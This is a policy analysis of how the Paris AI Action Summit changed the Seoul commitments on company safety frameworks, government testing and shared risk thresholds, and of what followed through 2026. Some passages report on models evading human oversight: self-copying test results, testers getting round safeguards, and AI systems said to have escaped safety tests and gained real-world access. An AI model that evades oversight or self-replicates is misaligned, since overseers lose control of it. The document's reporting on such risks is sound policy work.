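# The Paris AI Action Summit's turn from safety to innovation and its effect on companies' safety frameworks

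## What was promised at Seoul and what happened in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international meetings on AI, after the United Kingdom's at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and one in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, which South Korea and the UK hosted together. The series initially focused on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for dealing with the most severe of these dangers before the French summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work towards shared limits over the same period. In Paris, the hosts put innovation and investment first. The United States and the UK did not sign the summit's declaration, and three days later the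 UK renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Whether the Seoul promises survived this change in priorities depends largely on how much the companies and governments had committed to.

### What the companies promised

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks that September. Most follow the pattern METR describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, a level of capability or risk beyond which the model is intolerable unless the company reduces the risk. It tests its models against that threshold, typically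 before release and during training. When a model reaches it, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and adds safeguards against misuse. If those measures fall short, it holds back the release or stops development.

One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it.

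In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to follow this practice, which a few companies had already adopted. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs.

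Paragraph I commits the companies to assessing a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Paragraph II commits them to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also have to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold, explain how they chose it, and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. Paragraph III covers the mitigations. Under paragraph IV, the companies set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they continue to develop or deploy it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could keep the risk below it, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other four paragraphs cover investment in better methods,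 internal roles and resources, publication, and explaining how outsiders take part. To demonstrate all this, the companies were to publish a safety framework by the French summit.

That left each company a lot of discretion. It sets its own thresholds, judges its own models against them, and may change its approach later if it publishes the change and the reasons. The Commitments contain no penalty, and no outside body certifies that a company has kept them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Commitments in the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. He added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary promise.

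### The five jobs for governments

In what can be called the Seoul approach, companies write and publish their own safety frameworks, while governments advise on thresholds, test models and review progress at summits. No single document sets out the governments' role, so it has to be pieced together from the Commitments and the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full.

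| Job | Where it appears | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Advise companies on their thresholds | Commitments, paragraph II | Companies take input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate" |
| Test models, or have others test them | Commitments, paragraph I | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate", from independent evaluators, home governments or bodies those governments choose |
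| Receive what companies cannot publish | Commitments, paragraph VII | Companies "should still share" such details with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate" |
| Develop shared thresholds before the French summit | Ministerial Statement, W3 | Ministers "plan to collaborate", with an "ambition" of developing proposals |
| Hold the summit at which progress falls due | Deadlines in both texts | Implied by the deadlines; neither text describes a review |

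Paragraphs I, II and VII place duties only on companies. A company must consider its home government's advice and test results, but the government is not obliged to provide either, because governments were not parties to the Commitments. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For nine of the original sixteen companies that was the United States, so much depended on how interested the US government would be.

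In the Ministerial Statement, governments recognised their "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions. They planned to share testing methods through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test such models. The capabilities that concerned them included meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

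The ministers came closest to promising a deliverable in paragraph W3, where they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the French summit. The UK government's press release on the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds", which is firmer than what the ministers signed. In the press release, Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, said that companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would work together to set thresholds "where risks become severe". Without the countries' thresholds, each company would be measured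 only against its own.

Both deadlines were tied to the Paris summit, and at least one signatory expected a session on the frameworks there. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France.

### The Paris summit

The change of emphasis began with the name, when France followed Bletchley's AI Safety Summit with an AI Action Summit. The organisers promised "a week of tangible action" in the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Ministers at Seoul were already using the new title in May 2024, so the choice predates Donald Trump's election that November. Laura Caroli, in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, took the name to mean a move from safety to the adoption of AI. France also enlarged the event to more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries,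 whereas the UK had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries. The programme covered work, culture, energy and access for poorer countries as well as frontier risk.

The declaration leaked before the summit. Transformer's *Leaked* printed the full draft of 30 January 2025 and pointed out that it contained neither the thresholds of W3 nor any plan for developing them later. The text barely changed after that. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated to member states on 7 February, has the same paragraph on safety, word for word, as does the final version. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), EU governments' vote to endorse the statement closed on the evening of 6 February, with every delegation in favour.

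Work on the Seoul promises continued away from the main summit. On 7 February the OECD and AISI held an official side event at Palaiseau, outside Paris. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) tied the event directly to the Ministerial Statement. Staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI discussed how to set thresholds in practice. An earlier panel that morning was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?", which suggests that governments were far from agreeing on shared thresholds. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai also joined the Commitments that day.

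The summit proper opened on 10 February at the Grand Palais. President Emmanuel Macron closed the first day by announcing €109 billion of private investment in France, foreign and domestic, much of it for data centres (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He wanted France to go "faster and faster", offered investors 35 sites and ample nuclear electricity, and promised to cut procedures as the state had done to rebuild Notre-Dame. He did not mention the companies' safety frameworks. He left "smart regulation" for the next day's leaders' session, where he defended rules as a condition of public trust.

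In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that participating organisations had hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city rather than at the summit. CSIS likewise found that many signatories had met their commitments but that none presented its framework at the event, where companies preferred to show off new products. Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk goes too far, though. The Commitments came under the summit's official "Trust in AI" track, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), and the international network of AI safety institutes met during the summit. On the morning of 10 February, a panel that included a Japanese vice-minister and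 Cohere's head of research discussed progress under the Commitments. The think tank interface, which had a speaker on the panel, refers readers to the Élysée's programme in its notice, *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). But the hour-long panel fell well short of a session in which sixteen companies account for their frameworks to governments.

On 11 February US Vice President JD Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, which he dismissed as the title of an earlier summit. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He wanted international rules that foster the technology rather than strangle it. He attacked two European laws by name, both already in force: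 the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. Neither has much to do with voluntary frameworks for catastrophic risk, and a government could agree with all four of his points and still test models and advise on thresholds.

### The Paris statement

The summit's declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, deals with safety in one short paragraph. In the official English copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They then pledge to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency.

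Both the Paris statement and the Seoul leaders' declaration of 21 May 2024 only "note" the Commitments, which in diplomatic drafting means recording that they exist without endorsing them. Critics have made much of the verb in the Paris statement, but the larger change from W3 is that the statement contains no thresholds, no proposals for any, no definition of a dangerous capability and no new date by which governments would produce them. Nor does it provide for a later summit to look at the companies' frameworks. W3 called for proposals "for consideration in advance of" the summit, so their absence from the declaration does not prove that nobody had worked on them. Still, the governments reached their own deadline without adopting anything or explaining why. Vance's speech cannot have caused this change, since the paragraph had its final wording by 30 January.

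Reports of the number of signatories range from "about 60" to 61. The official list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), dated 11 February 2025, has 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Of the 27 countries that had backed W3 in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 also signed in Paris. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. The law firm Freshfields pointed out at the time of the Seoul summit that China took part in the talks but was not among the countries that agreed the Ministerial Statement. China did sign the Paris declaration, which does not include the thresholds planned in the Seoul statement.

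### The two refusals

A British government spokesperson explained its refusal to sign on the day. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". The UK did sign other summit agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

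Ministers kept to that wording for months. Lord Vallance (2025) repeated it almost exactly in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 26 February, and so did Baroness Twycross (2025) in a letter to another peer on 24 July. They did not identify the passages they objected to. When Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords on 29 April which words the government had wanted removed, Lord Vallance offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). A person close to the government gave the Financial Times a different account, saying the declaration's wording was "too restrictive" (report copied in Unique Tokens, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). The two accounts are compatible, since a text can be vague on one subject and restrictive on another, but only the complaint about vagueness is official. None of these explanations mentions the missing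 thresholds, which would have been an obvious example of poor "practical clarity".

The United States gave no official reason for not signing the declaration, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Several news reports used Vance's speech to explain the refusal. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), for example, quoted the vice president on regulation and censorship. This explanation is a reasonable inference about the administration's outlook, but the administration did not state it as an objection to the declaration.

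The rest comes from unnamed sources or speculation. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) cited reports that the Americans were concerned about the words "sustainable and inclusive", and RUSI's commentator said it was widely speculated that they disliked the diversity language. All of this fits the administration's known views. The most specific claim came from The Times, which, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported that the US had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

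If The Times was right, the drafters rejected two of the three conditions, since the final text cites the UN General Assembly and UNESCO and has a passage on AI and energy. The text does omit existential risk, but so did the draft of 30 January, so the French may have left it out without being asked. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction", Transformer reported.

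## Three readings of what Paris did to the Seoul approach

Commentators began judging the Paris summit before it had ended, and they drew three conclusions about its effect on the Seoul approach. Some thought Paris had broken the approach by removing the occasion on which companies answered to governments. Others welcomed the change as an overdue correction. A few thought the useful work could continue in a narrower form, run by security specialists and expert bodies. These views overlap. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, gave a damning account of the summit and also a detailed proposal for continuing the work without it.

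### Paris broke the approach

Writing for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed among Bletchley's ambitions a venue where leading companies would present and improve their safety frameworks. There were no penalties, so the main pressure on a company with a weak framework was having to defend it in front of ministers and competitors, and in Paris it hardly had to do so. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet also complained, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for the event.

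The forecaster Peter Wildeford (2025) argued in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that governments are supposed to tell companies what outcomes they want from voluntary commitments and press them to do more. Most frameworks still needed clearer thresholds, better tests of whether a model has reached one, and a plan for what to do when it has. Wildeford did not expect companies to invest more in any of this without public pressure, and thought the summit had applied none.

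Wildeford's example was Mistral, which had promised a framework at Seoul and had not produced one. He was more worried that nobody seemed to care. Mistral was also the host country's showpiece. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* described endless promotion of the company at the event and pointed out that a former French digital minister had co-founded it. If the French government had wanted to hold companies to their Seoul promises, it would have faced the awkward task of pressing Mistral first.

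Several days before the summit opened, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the leaked draft of the declaration was a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul and contained no action on AI risk. The criticism still applies to the final text, but it is not evidence of what officials and companies did in Paris.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, made the bleakest case in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Mowshowitz argued that voluntary commitments make sense only when there are few enough companies to hold responsible, the companies are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and governments are ready to step in if a company breaks its word. Mowshowitz thought only the first condition was more or less met, and had no faith that the Trump administration would intervene.

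Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", a phrase many reports repeated. His full statement, which Anthropic published that week, covers more than safety. He wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, the technology's security risks, and the disruption it could bring to labour markets. He was pleased that more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans, and he asked governments to enforce the transparency of those plans. He also asked them to help measure dangerous capabilities in models built in their countries, such as the ability to act autonomously or to assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, with third-party evaluators doing some of the work.

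Enforcement would go further than anything in the Seoul texts. But Amodei did not ask for the shared thresholds that ministers had planned, and a duty to publish would change little for Anthropic, which had released its own framework in 2023. The statement reads more like a request to give part of the Seoul approach legal force than a declaration that the approach was over.

So many companies kept their promise that it is fair to doubt that Paris broke the Seoul approach. Wildeford saw the new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as a sign that voluntary commitments were working as designed, and credited the summit with prompting them. Even Mowshowitz expected safety frameworks to be the summits' concrete legacy. But this evidence only covers the period before the deadline, and companies can rush to meet a date even if nobody inspects the results. Their conduct after the February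 2025 deadline is a better test of whether they needed a summit's attention to keep their commitments.

### Paris corrected a mistake

Two groups that agree on little else welcomed the change of direction. Free-market commentators thought the earlier summits were too cautious. In the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, Adam Thierer praised Vance's speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be shown to be safe before people may use it freely. He called the earlier summits "pessimistic and foreboding" and said campaigners had used them to seek a slowdown or even a pause in AI development.

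Thierer argued mainly that delaying AI would hurt people, because the technology could improve health care, create jobs and strengthen national security. He thought heavy rules would favour the large companies that can afford to comply with them, and would weaken Western firms as a whole, leaving authoritarian governments to fill the gap. He saw the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just released a strong model at low cost, as a warning that America's lead was not secure.

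Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift" and took the renaming of AISI as a sign that other countries agreed. The Chamber wanted new rules to match the level of risk and to rely mainly on existing law. Its immediate concern was Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia, where legislators were considering AI laws that it compared to the EU's.

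Neither piece mentions the Seoul commitments. Both target binding regulation, which is very different from a company's own safety framework. Free-market writers can be supportive of voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 the White House and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, signed a voluntary plan built on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the plan a positive step in many ways. Thierer's argument is stronger against the officially agreed thresholds that governments never delivered under the Seoul approach, because those could easily have become the basis for laws.

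The claim about incumbents is weaker than it sounds. Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said in the institute's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that DeepSeek's success had demolished it. But a newcomer's success under few rules does not show that newcomers would do equally well under many. Wildeford and Mowshowitz gave a better answer when they noted that the biggest technology companies had generally lobbied against regulation. The Commitments also don't require a new company to meet a framework designed by its rivals.

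The other group to welcome the change thought the safety agenda was too narrow. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the declaration's move away from rhetoric about existential threats and preferred its attention to human rights, sustainability, inclusion and the future of work. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, went further and called the summit "a triumph of clarity and purpose" because it had turned from speculative dangers to problems people already have.

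The Oxford authors wanted more regulation than Vance did. They took seriously his warning that large companies might use safety rules to protect themselves, but replied that anyone worried about market power should enforce competition law, which they doubted the Trump administration would do. They too called the summit a missed opportunity in their title, by which they meant an opportunity for democracies to agree on a common approach to regulation. So they approved of the new subjects but were disappointed by how little governments did about them.

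Others who cared about the same subjects were harsher. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* warned from the summit that the race between countries was about to eclipse the public-interest vision the summit was supposed to promote. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the summit's statement neither built on earlier safety commitments nor offered tools for holding companies accountable.

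The summit also produced some gains. Mike Bracken, a consultant on digital government, told Computer Weekly that new institutions and money mattered far more than a communiqué, and pointed to Current AI, a public-interest foundation launched at the summit. Wildeford put its initial funding at $400 million. But a government can pay for such a foundation and still ask companies about their safety frameworks, so a broader agenda did not require France to drop the thresholds.

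### The approach survives in a narrower form

Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to repair the damage he described at the next summit, in India. He argued that a meeting covering extreme risks, economic growth and social harms together would set their advocates against each other and produce watered-down results. He thought safety and security needed their own channels, with technical and security experts closely involved.

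The work would start with the US and UK institutes, which had the most relevant expertise and were already collaborating. They would test frontier models before release, try to break the models' safeguards, and help companies strengthen their frameworks. Allied countries could join later through the international network of institutes, and a country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides find common ground. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Washington might accept this, since focusing on a few advanced models does not require the society-wide regulation that Vance had attacked.

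Campos and Touzet were more attached to the summits. They suggested splitting future ones into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI in the public interest. In case that failed, they proposed a new forum modelled on a 1955 conference in Geneva, which was held to share knowledge about civilian uses of nuclear power and had helped bring about international discussion of nuclear safety during the Cold War. They also hoped that Britain and the EU would form a bloc on AI risk management. They wrote that Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement "can be interpreted" as a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley.

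Britain's refusal to sign can be read that way, but the interpretation is generous. It fits the official complaint about national security and Britain's continued funding of AISI. Tasioulas and colleagues, however, saw strategic alignment with the US and an existing preference for lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh was ruder, writing in a social media post that Mowshowitz collected that Britain's one coherent policy was to avoid annoying the Americans. The refusal is compatible with all of these motives, so AISI's later work is much better evidence of what Britain wanted to preserve.

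A narrower approach would also lose some of what Seoul promised. If two governments' experts test models and advise companies in private, the other countries that planned shared thresholds would have no obvious role, and the public would learn only what the experts and companies choose to publish. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, still considered the summit series the best hope for coordination, partly because it included countries such as Brazil, India and China. But some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

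### Who changed their mind

A few opinions shifted within days. Mowshowitz first wrote that the summits could still be turned around, but abandoned that view before publishing. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. When Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, reportedly said the government would force companies to give AISI their models for testing, Ó hÉigeartaigh jokingly took back "every mean thing" he had said about the UK.

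Wildeford expected the dismissal of safety to pass and the mood of 2026 to be different again, because the consensus on AI had been very different in each year since 2022. For about a year this looked doubtful. Kraus found in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) that the G7's statement on AI in summer 2025 did not contain the word "safety". The Delhi summit of February 2026 continued the move towards adoption and development, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and this time the United States endorsed the declaration.

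The mood later changed. By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed this shift to the abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to a few companies. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also suggested an international body to bring states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Their statement cited AI systems that had recently escaped safety tests and gained access to real-world systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested in 2025 that a serious incident might revive interest in the risks.

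Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the 2025 summit, changed his position most clearly. On 9 November 2026 he gathered leaders, researchers and company executives, in person and by video, to discuss what he now called real risks to collective security. Ten companies, including Mistral, and six countries signed the resulting Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the text set no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Wildeford was therefore right about the mood, but the governments in Paris had still not produced the thresholds they had planned at Seoul.

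### What would settle the argument

Thierer and Miotti disagree partly about how much to give up for the sake of caution, which is a question of values that no record of events can settle. The rest of the dispute depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether governments stopped doing their part after Paris. If their institutes kept testing models and advising companies, losing the summit as a venue did less harm than its critics feared, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower version was already under way. If the testing and advice also dwindled, little remained of the Seoul approach besides the companies' own documents.

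The second question is whether the companies stopped doing their part. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. To blame Paris for that, one would also have to show that the companies weakened them because governments had stopped asking, and not because their competitors were catching up.

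## Whether governments gave up their part

After Paris, governments continued some of the work they had taken on at Seoul and dropped the rest. Britain's institute and its American counterpart continued to test models, though the American one was renamed and given a smaller political role. Governments never produced the shared thresholds, and they stopped using the summits to ask companies about their frameworks. The biggest changes came from outside the summits. The EU and California passed laws that cover safety frameworks, and by the summer of 2026 the US government was influencing when companies could release their most capable models.

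### Testing the models

Peter Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose work would include AI-generated images of child abuse. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

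In the same press release Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later his ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) described security as one of the "priorities they have always focussed on". AISI's founding paper of November 2023 had also listed biased outputs among the harms it meant to evaluate, so this description is not quite right. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, including one that supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. But those programmes cannot replace a team of testers with access to unreleased models.

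Loss of control matters more to the Seoul approach than bias does. Ministers had named a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible severe risk, but the press release on the new name didn't mention it. Kyle included it in his letter, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights.

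AISI's later work supports Kyle on this point. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-copying down into steps such as obtaining computing power and stealing a model's weights. The best models managed many of the steps but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks. That July AISI launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and found that success rates on self-copying tests had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. So although the institute had dropped a subject that was marginal to the Seoul commitments, it had expanded its work on human control of AI, which was central to them.

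The AI Now Institute's directors had criticised the Paris summit. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw AISI's work with defence scientists as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear models for such uses before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

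The government had just given Khlaaf an example by announcing, in the same press release that renamed AISI, an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the wider economy. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but ministers now wanted Anthropic's help with growth while their own institute tested the company's models. AISI cannot be fully independent of the companies as long as it relies on them for early access. It has still published results that embarrass them. Its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined for the *Trends Report*. Those tests did not measure whether a model is reliable enough for defence work, so that part of Khlaaf's criticism stands.

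Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the change alongside an attempt in the Senate to stop states from regulating AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was still responsible for arranging voluntary tests with companies, and its priorities included cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also became responsible for assessing foreign models, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's.

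Testing is the job that governments kept up best. In the US, CAISI continued to test models throughout the Trump administration's first year. Its predecessor had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By mid-2026 the American programme therefore covered more leading companies than it had before the Paris summit. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) goes too far when it describes the administration's first year as the systematic dismantling of "every meaningful AI safety effort" that Biden had built.

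### Advice on thresholds

It is harder to tell how much governments advised companies on their thresholds, because most such conversations are private. The best public record covers the workshop that AISI and the OECD held alongside the Paris summit. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists the EU's AI Office, the French non-profit SaferAI, and specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries among the participants.

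In aviation, where thresholds are mature, the US regulator requires the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for frontier AI, because the models are new, change constantly and have countless uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when engineers began discussing thresholds for it.

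Companies mostly avoid the problem by setting thresholds for capabilities, which both they and governments can test. But finding that a model can help a novice with one stage of making a pathogen does not show how much more likely an attack has become, and several participants said it was difficult to estimate risks from capabilities. They also pointed out that "how safe is safe enough?" is a question of values, which experts should not settle alone.

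The participants noticed that companies had independently chosen to guard against similar dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and models acting autonomously. This could have been the basis for a shared list, but the workshop produced no proposals. The organisers closed with questions that included what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Ministers had given themselves nine months for this work, and at the end of that time their experts were still discussing the basics.

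No joint proposals followed, and neither the leaders' call of September 2026 nor the Paris Call that November supplied the missing limits.

The United States created its own threshold in 2026. An executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the agencies were also to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". This threshold differs greatly from those planned at Seoul, because it covers only cyber capabilities and determines which models qualify for review rather than which risks are intolerable. It is also secret, so other countries cannot adopt it.

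### The summit in India

At the next summit after Paris, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the host asked frontier companies for two voluntary commitments. The companies would share aggregated, anonymised information about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, and improve the testing of models in different languages and settings.

The second commitment has some bearing on safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit had already recognised the need for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. But neither commitment concerned the companies' thresholds or what the companies would do if they reached them.

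Reviewing the companies' progress is therefore the job that governments most clearly abandoned. France could at least cite a panel on the Seoul commitments, but a year later the companies' new promises were about other subjects.

### From promises to laws

State legislators took up safety frameworks as the summits' focus moved elsewhere. After California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, legislators in several states shifted from making developers liable for harm to requiring them to disclose their precautions. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan, all of which would have required large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risk. California's bill, SB 53, became law that September and took effect in January 2026.

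By contrast, the EU's AI Act places duties on every company that offers the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of meeting those duties. A company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

| | EU Code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
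|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| What they write | A framework with the company's own risk levels, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | A framework on thresholds for catastrophic risk, mitigations, security and the use of outside assessors |
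| What they publish | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The framework, with redactions where necessary, and the reasons for any significant change within 30 days |
| What they give the government | The framework and a report on each model | Notice of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models in internal use |
| What they must follow | Their framework, going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable | Their own published framework |
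| Who enforces it | The European Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act, with fines since August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

Both texts give governments more of the information that companies cannot publish than the Seoul commitments did. A European regulator now receives companies' full frameworks, and a Californian agency receives confidential summaries about models that the public may never see.

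California's law and the EU's code of practice both leave the company to choose its own thresholds. This matters most in California, where the attorney general can punish a developer for breaking its framework but has little power over one that promised too little. A company can also relax its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. The EU's AI Office has more room to argue that a framework is inadequate, but the EU has settled only which dangers signatories must consider, not what level of each is unacceptable.

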